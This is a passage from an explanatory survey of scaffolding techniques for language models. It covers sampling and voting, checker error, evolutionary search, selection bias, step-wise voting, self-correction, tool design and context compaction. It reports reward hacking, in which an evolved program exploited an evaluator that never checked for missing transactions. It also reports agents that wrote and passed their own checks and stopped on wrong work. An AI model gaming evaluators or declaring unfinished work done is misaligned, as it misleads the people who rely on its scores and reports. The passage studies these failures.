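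Attempts are correlated for the same reason. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, so the second will probably fail too. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation beyond that explained by task difficulty when the model starts each attempt afresh, though a scaffold can add some by giving every attempt the same flawed plan. Adding a second model has limited benefit because different models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculates that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH would add 5 points of coverage if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any of 175 submitted systems.

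Correlation also limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate average ability from repeated runs. Bay and Yearick show that if two attempts at the same task have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ attempts give only as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand attempts at each of 100 tasks give about as precise an estimate of the average as one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks.

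### Voting and scoring

The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer. It works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer. If the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote over hundreds of attempts will almost always be right, even though a single attempt is usually wrong. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the same vote will almost always be wrong, while a single attempt would still be right 30% of the time.

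More votes therefore can't raise accuracy above the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Brown and colleagues found this limit on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy after selection rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. A plain vote over whole answers is also little use for programs or essays, because two correct ones are rarely identical, although a scaffold can sometimes vote on single steps instead.

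A scoring model doesn't need matching answers, because it gives each attempt a number and the scaffold keeps the highest. The 2024 experiments used a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and its performance levelled off at about 100 attempts, as voting did. Later scoring models have done much better on some tasks. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained scorer chose among 32 attempts at Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. On puzzles with both right and wrong attempts, its error rate was 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. Countdown doesn't need a trained scorer, since a few lines of code can check an answer exactly, but the result is evidence that a model can learn to recognise right answers.

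A scorer that is good in one subject can be poor in another. Iyengar tested a score that combines the opinions of many weaker checkers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, choosing the answer with the highest score was right 86 to 93% of the time, while language models acting as judges chose correctly about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the combined score was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge.

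Judges also share blind spots, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judge models, so a majority vote tends not to catch them. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one changed accuracy there by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors were less alike, nine calls added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

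### The ceiling set by an imperfect checker

Coverage turns directly into performance only when the checker makes no mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean comes close because it checks every step of a formal proof. A scaffold can keep sampling until a proof passes, and users can then trust that proof, provided the formal statement matches what its author meant. Software tests are weaker because a program can pass them all and still be wrong on an untested input.

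Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, both terms in the denominator equal 0.09, so half of the accepted answers are right. If $f$ falls to 0.01, the share rises to about 91%.

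More attempts do raise the chance that the checker accepts something. If the scaffold submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar shows that its chance of success is the share above multiplied by $1-(1-s)^k$, where $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$ is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. For the same task and the two checkers, this gives:

| Attempts | Coverage | Success, 10% false acceptance | Success, 1% false acceptance |
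|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

The two checkers give similar results after five attempts, but by twenty the worse one has nearly reached its ceiling. Harder tasks need a better checker because wrong attempts outnumber right ones by more. At $p = 0.01$, even with the checker that has 1% false acceptance, only 48% of accepted attempts are correct.

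Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated sampling is limited by tests that accept wrong programs. They let models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the benchmark's own tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much larger hidden set of tests. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Some models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of samples.

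They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When they assumed the harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the computation used. This is because easy problems drop out after a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong. The best number varied a good deal with the model and the assumed harm, so "five or fewer" isn't a general rule.

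Iyengar reports that GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a far weaker model. This is compatible with the critique because stronger models make subtler mistakes but fewer of them. If the strong model were right on 90% of attempts and the weak one on 10%, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. A checker's error rates measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

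A checker that rejects right answers is usually less harmful than one that accepts wrong answers, because the scaffold can make another attempt. It can still lower the success rate when there is only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt through a model that judges patches reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to submit a single attempt unfiltered and apply a strict threshold only with about four or more attempts. More attempts can't fix some wrong rejections. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct, often because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one.

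### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search builds new attempts from the better earlier ones instead of starting each from scratch. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The scaffold keeps a population of programs, gives some of the better ones to a language model to modify, scores the results and adds the best to the population, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes.

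Taking many attempts and choosing one suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the method to finding how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. A program can check a proposed grid exactly, and a valid grid with more ones than any before is a new result no matter how the search found it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports discoveries on open problems in mathematics, as well as algorithms that now run in Google's infrastructure.

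It is less clear that the evolution is responsible for the results. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler scaffolds on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. One scaffold sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of score. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second scaffold did so on six. The second scaffold also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

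AlphaEvolve did far better than the $20 methods on one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the best of the $20 methods found one of 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't attribute the gap to its search method alone.

How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions, and all three of their methods reached 0.3482. Users of AlphaEvolve have had to do similar work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that steered the system towards valid solutions.

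Search can also exploit the evaluator's mistakes. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with forty separate runs of 200 steps for each method. On one task, scheduling 100 transactions as quickly as possible, one method scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Its program scheduled only one transaction, and the evaluator didn't check for missing ones. This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that doesn't serve the measure's purpose. The ranking of the methods also often depended on the number of runs. On another task, the method that came last with a single run came first with forty.

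Only two of that method's forty runs ended with the exploit, a rate of 5%. The coverage formula also applies to unwanted solutions. At that rate, a researcher who runs the method once will probably not see the exploit, but one who runs it forty times has an 87% chance of finding it. Because the exploit has the top score, a researcher who finds it will also select it.

### Why the best score is too high

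Even with an unbiased evaluator, the winner of a large search tends to look better than it is. A measured score is the true value plus an error, and picking the highest score favours candidates whose errors raised their scores. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest scorer will land about 2.65 standard errors above its true value on average. On a test of 100 tasks where every method's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the winner will score about 63%.

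The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.03 standard errors for the best of four to 1.77 for the best of sixteen. Many papers use the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$, which is too high for this few candidates and gives 3.17 for 150. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines an optimiser that scored 20 versions of its instructions on 50 math problems. If no version had been better than the original, the approximation would predict an apparent gain of 8.3 points. Resampling the actual data gave a median of 6.2, which is still large enough to be mistaken for a useful improvement.

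Usually the candidates do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If true values vary between candidates with standard deviation $s$, and the independent errors have standard deviation $e$, the expected real part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

of the measured lead, assuming both are normally distributed. When the two spreads are equal, half of the lead is luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked this kind of model on systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winning rewrite's lead was real, depending on the task and model.

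The distinction matters when reading some of the larger claims about this bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calculates that a company could gain about 56 points on Arena, a ranking of chat models, by testing 50 variants and publishing only the best. Nearly all of that gain comes from differences in the variants' true quality, which has a standard deviation of 20 points in the example. The company therefore has a better variant, and most of its advantage would remain if it were retested, though rivals who submitted a single model may well call the practice unfair.

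Reusing the same test items lets luck accumulate. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final score on the items used for selection exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When one model started from instructions that were already competent, loops with 16 items appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on fresh items fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't reliably help. Larger tests reduce the bias, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving it on a leaderboard takes about four times as many tasks.

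Searches for better scaffolds have the same problem. Gideoni and colleagues compared three automated methods for designing scaffolds for competition math questions. The winning designs scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than on the questions used to select them, and did worse on the test than a plain majority vote. The test questions were probably harder, but the majority vote's score fell by only about 5 points. Rescoring the most promising designs with more repetitions before choosing one produced a better scaffold, about as good as a vote over ten answers.

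Testing the winner on new tasks from the same source removes the bias, because its luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. In the example of 150 equal methods, the winner's expected score falls back to 50%. The new score still has some error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, as much as many of the gains that researchers hope to detect. The bias also returns if researchers use the new test to choose a method. A researcher who runs the top ten methods on a held-out test and reports the best of them is selecting again, though from fewer candidates.

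Google researchers found this gap in safety work when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a single search over about 2,500 designs. The winners improved on the starting design, but by less on the test data than the scores optimised in the search had suggested. The automated researchers that tried roughly 150 methods for each alignment failure faced the same risk, so their results depend heavily on tests that weren't used to choose among the methods.

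## Breaking a task into steps and correcting errors

Choosing among complete attempts works poorly on long tasks, because a single mistake can spoil an attempt and few attempts avoid every mistake. A scaffold can instead split the task into steps and catch an error before later steps build on it. Each model call then involves a smaller problem, its prompt can leave out whatever that step doesn't need, and its result is short enough to check.

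### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then $p^n$. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Now suppose the scaffold makes three independent calls for every step and takes the majority answer. The majority is right if at least two of the calls are right, which has probability

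$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.9997.$$

All 100 steps then succeed about 97% of the time. If the scaffold instead used the same 300 calls to make three complete attempts, at least two would be right only about 30% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the task length at which the chance of success drops to one half. This length is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, or about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. Raising per-step reliability by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

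The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, the models made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were affected too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. A model that did not reason this way did better when it was shown only the most recent turns.

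Part of the benefit of a fresh call is that the model can't see its earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found something similar with puzzles. One step per call usually worked better than letting the model do as many steps as it could before restarting from the current position, although GPT-5.2 did better with the longer stretches on the larger puzzles.

### A million steps without an error

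A majority of three is not enough for very long tasks. At 99.97% per step, a million steps would still contain about 300 errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter rule in a system called MAKER, which keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

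$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, this leaves about one error in 100 million steps, so a million steps all succeed about 99% of the time. A task a thousand times longer would need only $k = 5$ for a 90% chance of success. The number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of the task's length, which is why the method can be practical.

Voting is affordable only if the steps are small. Two calls that each make 1,000 moves will almost never agree on all of them, so the scaffold would have to sample for a very long time before any answer built up a lead. If each move is 99% reliable, voting on 1,000-move answers costs more than ten thousand times as much as voting on single moves, according to the cost formula in the same paper.

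Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call to the model received the rules, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The scaffold accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long replies tended to come from confused reasoning. About one in ten long replies was wrong, compared with something like one in a thousand shorter ones.

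Meyerson and colleagues supplied the correct decomposition. Every prompt contained the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. They also fixed the size of a step in advance. No call had to look ahead or decide how to approach the puzzle, because they wanted to measure how reliably models carry out a known procedure. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle too. The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make execution reliable, but not that a system can find the right steps for a problem nobody has solved.

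### When voting fails

The calculations above assume that errors are independent, and one move in the Hanoi run came close to violating that assumption. It needed 18 rounds of voting, while most moves needed three. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These replies contained the same illegal move, but the model wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the votes.

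Such errors seem to be rare in the Towers of Hanoi. In two test runs over 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong twice. They are much more common when models judge whether something is true or correct. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated how much two voters' errors shared a common source, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three barely helped. For models from different families, the median was still about 0.6.

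In their model, even an unlimited number of voters leaves an error rate of

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.6$, each step fails about 0.13% of the time however many votes the scaffold collects, and 100 steps succeed about 87% of the time. Three independent voters gave 97%.

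Requiring more agreement among runs doesn't necessarily help either. *IRIS* (2026) describes a system for studying phase transitions in materials, in which models either choose a fix for a failed calculation or hand it to a person. Its developers ran each of 53 cases ten times and tried applying a fix only if enough runs chose it. Raising the requirement hardly reduced harmful fixes, because the models chose them consistently.

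The clearest example is Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the winning strategy, as in the Hanoi experiment, and had them vote on each step. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves, but o4-mini finished just 16% of games. Most steps were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece when copying a long row of the same colour. Adding votes on those steps makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

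Their remedy was to give up some of the isolation. When votes on a step disagree, the scaffold has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and counts what each prediction implies for the disputed step. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens. The method can't catch an error on which all the first votes agree. Different steps were hard for different models, so voting across a mix of models might work better here than Li and Hai's correlations suggest.

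Some tasks are also hard to split. In both puzzles the current position contains everything the next call needs, but in research or debugging, a detail from the third step may not seem worth passing on and then turn out to matter at the fortieth. Steps can also interact. Two calls that each saw one half of the median program would have had trouble noticing that the corrected formula was incompatible with the loader. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems have a usable decomposition that a system could find at reasonable cost.

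### Rereading an answer

Asking the model to review its own answer is a way to correct errors that takes less compute. Early papers reported large gains from this, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, but without them it fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions, but all four models tested lost accuracy without the correct answers, on both GSM8K and a set of common-sense questions.

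Another reported gain from revision came from a weak first prompt. In a constrained-writing task, the requirements were clearer in the revision prompt than in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

The underlying problem was that the models couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) showed that a model could often fix a mistake when told where it was.

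Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and often go back over it. *AhaPro* (2026) also mentions SCoRe, which trains self-correction directly with reinforcement learning. The evidence mostly suggests that reasoning models do well for reasons other than catching their own mistakes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models did after reaching a first answer to a math problem. More than 90% of their rechecks confirmed the answer already given, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. Training on examples with more rechecks raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

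d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of approach partway through the reasoning, in over a million transcripts. These were rare and seldom improved accuracy. Prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain did help, so a scaffold may do better to ask for a second look selectively than after every answer.

Rereading does better in more recent results. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models revise their answers on seven sets of tasks. The largest gains were on a logic problem called SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors there and spoiled at most 2.1% of the answers. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it spoiled up to 13%, though it usually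 fixed more than it spoiled. In one word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues when revising and scored lower.

Rereading an answer no longer seems to make it worse as a rule, and it seems to help most when the model can check the answer against explicit conditions. But Stav and colleagues compare the revised answer with a single first answer, even though revision takes two or three calls. Their results therefore don't show whether using those calls for a vote among several answers would work better. For SAT, as for Countdown, a short program can check answers instead of the model.

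### Feedback from outside the model

Test output gives the model new information, and the result doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. The output often also locates the error, which is the hardest part of error correction for models. A failed test reports the input and the wrong result, and Lean reports the line where a proof fails.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how agents responded to 192 signs of failure, such as error messages, on difficult command-line tasks. The agents usually diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair, which resolved the failure in 116 of 133 cases. They were much less reliable at judging whether they had finished. Many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent wrote its own check, passed it and stopped, although the work was still wrong.

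However, the scaffold has to tell the model when something goes wrong. One scaffold in the study set no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned. The model received no error message, so it could not try to fix the problem. Another scaffold stopped an agent that kept repeating the same failed action. This saves money, but it ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero.

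### Planning before acting

Outside of puzzles, the scaffold usually prompts a model to choose the steps. In a separate planning call, the model can consider the whole task before the details of any one part fill the context. Plans are also short, so the scaffold can compare several or show one to a person before the work begins.

Planning doesn't help when a model's mistakes come from carrying out the plan. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier experiments in which models did little better on long puzzles after being given the winning strategy, although the same models could write a program that solved them. When a plan is exact enough to write as code, the best scaffold is often one that lets the model write the code and has a computer run it.

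In a small, separate experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the system find its own steps. One group of model calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, and another group voted on the proposals. The scaffold repeated this on each part, then took votes on the partial answers as it combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is an easy case because the standard method appears many times in models' training data. If most votes go to a bad plan, voting on the later steps just makes the system carry it out more reliably.

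A plan made before any action can rest on a false assumption. A planner given only the user's complaint about sales.txt would probably have proposed repairing the median function, and an agent that saw only that step might never have looked at the loader. Guo and colleagues say scaffolds which only prepare the model's input cannot detect when the work is drifting off course. In Starace's tests on GAIA, fixed plans helped one model and hurt another.

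An agent can also stick to a bad plan after seeing evidence that it isn't working. The plan stays in the context, and a model tends to continue in line with its context. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved an agent building on its own earlier mistakes. Some agents misjudged their progress because they trusted what they had written before. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

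Li and colleagues found that agents changed strategy in response to only 16 of 192 signs of failure, and all 16 changes resolved the problem. Agents probably switched when a better approach was obvious, so forcing them to switch more often would not always work. Still, a scaffold can make switching easier by prompting for a new plan after a set number of failed attempts and giving the planner the error messages along with the old plan. Replanning after every step would use more compute and lose much of the benefit of having a plan, so the sensible number of failures to allow depends on how much compute each attempt uses.

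## Tools, context and memory

When a model replans after a failure, it has only the information the scaffold has put in its prompt. The tools determine what can reach the prompt, and the scaffold's rules for managing context determine how long it stays there.

### An interface designed for a model

Early coding agents mostly worked through a Linux shell, the text command line that programmers use. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and redesigned the commands it used. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with a plain shell and 18% with the new interface.

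A plain shell is hard for a model to use well. Printing a file can fill the context with thousands of irrelevant lines. To change a few lines, the model has to rewrite the whole file or write a terse substitution command, and neither method shows the result. In SWE-agent, the file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the number of lines above and below them. The edit command replaces a range of lines and then displays the new version. If an edit introduces a serious syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. Searches return at most 50 matches, and if there are more, the model gets a message telling it to be more specific. When a command prints nothing, the scaffold adds a line confirming that the command ran.

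Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent as designed | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| Old outputs stay in the context in full | 15.0% |

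The one-by-one search copied the way people search in an editor, and it did worse than having no search commands. Agents stepped through every match until they used up their budget or context window. Some of the other differences are small enough that a rerun might produce them by chance, since three percentage points is only nine tasks. There is some further evidence for the syntax check, though. Agents eventually got an edit accepted 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an attempt had failed, so early errors tended to lead to more errors.

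The usual interface is now simpler. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes current best practice as a shell plus an editor that finds an exact piece of text and replaces it. Matching text avoids relying on line numbers, which shift after every edit. mini-SWE-agent does well with a shell alone, so even the editor may be unnecessary for many bug fixes. Developers now train models on this kind of work, so SWE-agent's seven-point gain is a poor guide to what a new interface would add today.

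### What happens in a long run

Suppose an agent has to turn the median program into a sales-reporting tool with 40 features. The first prompt contains the scaffold's instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. Every file the agent opens and every command it runs then adds text, and the scaffold sends all of it again with the next call. If the first prompt has $b$ tokens and each step adds $d$, then $n$ calls use

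$$nb + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With $b = 5{,}000$ and $d = 2{,}000$, the hundredth prompt is about 203,000 tokens long and the run has used 10.4 million. A model with a context window of 200,000 tokens couldn't accept that prompt. An agent can get this far on a single request, since it may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out.

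Before the window fills, the scaffold has to shorten the history. SWE-agent keeps the five most recent outputs and collapses each older one to a single line. Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands have a model summarise the history once it passes a set length, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code. The run then continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, or context compression. Of the coding sessions examined in *TraceLab* (2026), 9.7% went through at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each.

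Suppose that at step 20 the agent noticed that one supplier writes the day before the month, and at step 60 it gave up on a date library that wouldn't install. The summary lists the finished features and marks date handling as in progress, but leaves out both facts. The supplier's file is still on the disk, but the agent has no reason to open it again, so it reads 3 April as 4 March. The failed installation left nothing on the disk, so the agent tries to install the library again.

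A scaffold can have the agent keep notes in files so that it doesn't rely on one summary. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* describes a set-up in which the first session creates a progress file and makes the first entry in Git, a system that records every saved version of the code. Notes from a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference, also mention a start-up script and a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. Each later session starts with an empty context, so the agent reads the progress file and the Git history to find out where the work stands, makes some progress, and leaves an update for the next session. Several agents can share findings through files in the same way.

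The progress file is also a model-written summary, and it could omit the supplier's date format just as easily. The file's advantage is that the agent can check it against the code and rerun the tests. This makes it easy to confirm a note that a feature works, but it would reveal the missing date format only if somebody had written a test for it.

### What compaction loses

No method of summarising can guarantee to keep everything a task will need, and *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument why. Because a summary is shorter than the history, two different histories $H_1$ and $H_2$ can produce the same summary, $C(H_1) = C(H_2)$. If a later step depends on something that differs between them, the summary can't supply it. A model could still guess well what will matter, so how much this limits it in practice depends on how often it guesses wrong.

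Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAct-Bench* on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the compressed version. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

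These figures probably exaggerate the loss in ordinary use. Even with its full history, an agent might sometimes need a few more actions than the run it was copying. The compression was also severe for such short histories, which averaged under 9,000 tokens for a complete programming run. The comparison between programming and web research is more informative. When interrupted three quarters of the way through, the agent finished 86.1% of programming tasks but only 34.6% of web-research tasks. When interrupted after one quarter, it finished 64.0% of programming tasks and 52.9% of web-research tasks.

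The programming agent's work was already in the files. When Chen and colleagues had it continue from the late interruption with no history or summary, it still solved 71.9%, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files with the same number of actions. After the early interruption, the summary didn't help, since the agent solved 66.7% without one. In web research, by contrast, almost everything the agent had learned was in its context.

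Omissions account for about 90% of the compaction failures in *Slipstream* (2026), which covers browsing and coding agents. In one of the other cases, a browsing agent had confirmed that the answer to a clue was Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced his name with an invented one. Chen and colleagues found that agents often repeated work after an omission until they ran out of actions, but were more likely to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled. Gemini CLI is the only scaffold in the *Inside the Scaffold* comparison that has the model check its summary for missing information.

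### Adding parts one at a time

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested compaction and other common scaffold parts by adding them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent. They used two models on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, the agent writes a program from scratch to match a reference program that it can run. Without additions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1%.

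A tool registry, which gave the model separate tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files, raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.5. A subagent is a separate model loop that starts with an empty history, does one job and returns its result. Task-specific subagents raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek's by 4.5. They studied the reference program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the final submission. General subagents, with roles such as architect and tester, lowered both models' scores.

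A to-do list for planning and skill files, which are written procedures that the model loads on demand, both gave small gains that could easily be noise. DeepSeek benefited more from skill files than Qwen did. Context compression lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points.

Hu and colleagues attribute the damage from compression to lost requirements and debugging details. Compression reduced input tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, and most of the saving came from shorter runs. Qwen's average fell from 104 steps to 62, and DeepSeek's from 142 to 54. The agents may also have stopped early because they could no longer see what was left to do. Full summaries were probably rare, since the limit was 350,000 tokens and the average prompt without compression was about 38,000 for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek. The module also moved large outputs into files and left only a short preview in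 the prompt, which may have done more harm than the summaries.

With every part switched on, the scaffold scored 50.3% with Qwen and 51.4% with DeepSeek, within about two points of Claude Code. The gains of 7.4 and 6.2 points are larger than any single part's, but smaller than the sum of the separate gains from the tools and task-specific subagents. Hu and colleagues didn't test a version that left out only the two harmful parts.

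Two transcripts show what the full scaffold changed. While rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the basic agent ran the reference program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With the full scaffold, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the basic agent ran the reference too rarely, only 3 times, and passed 62% of the tests. With the full scaffold, the agent ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

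These results may not carry over to other tasks. The successful subagents were designed for a task with a reference program to copy, which most tasks lack. Hu and colleagues also found that the value of a complex scaffold depends on both the task and the model. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode.

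### Three scaffolds on 642 tasks

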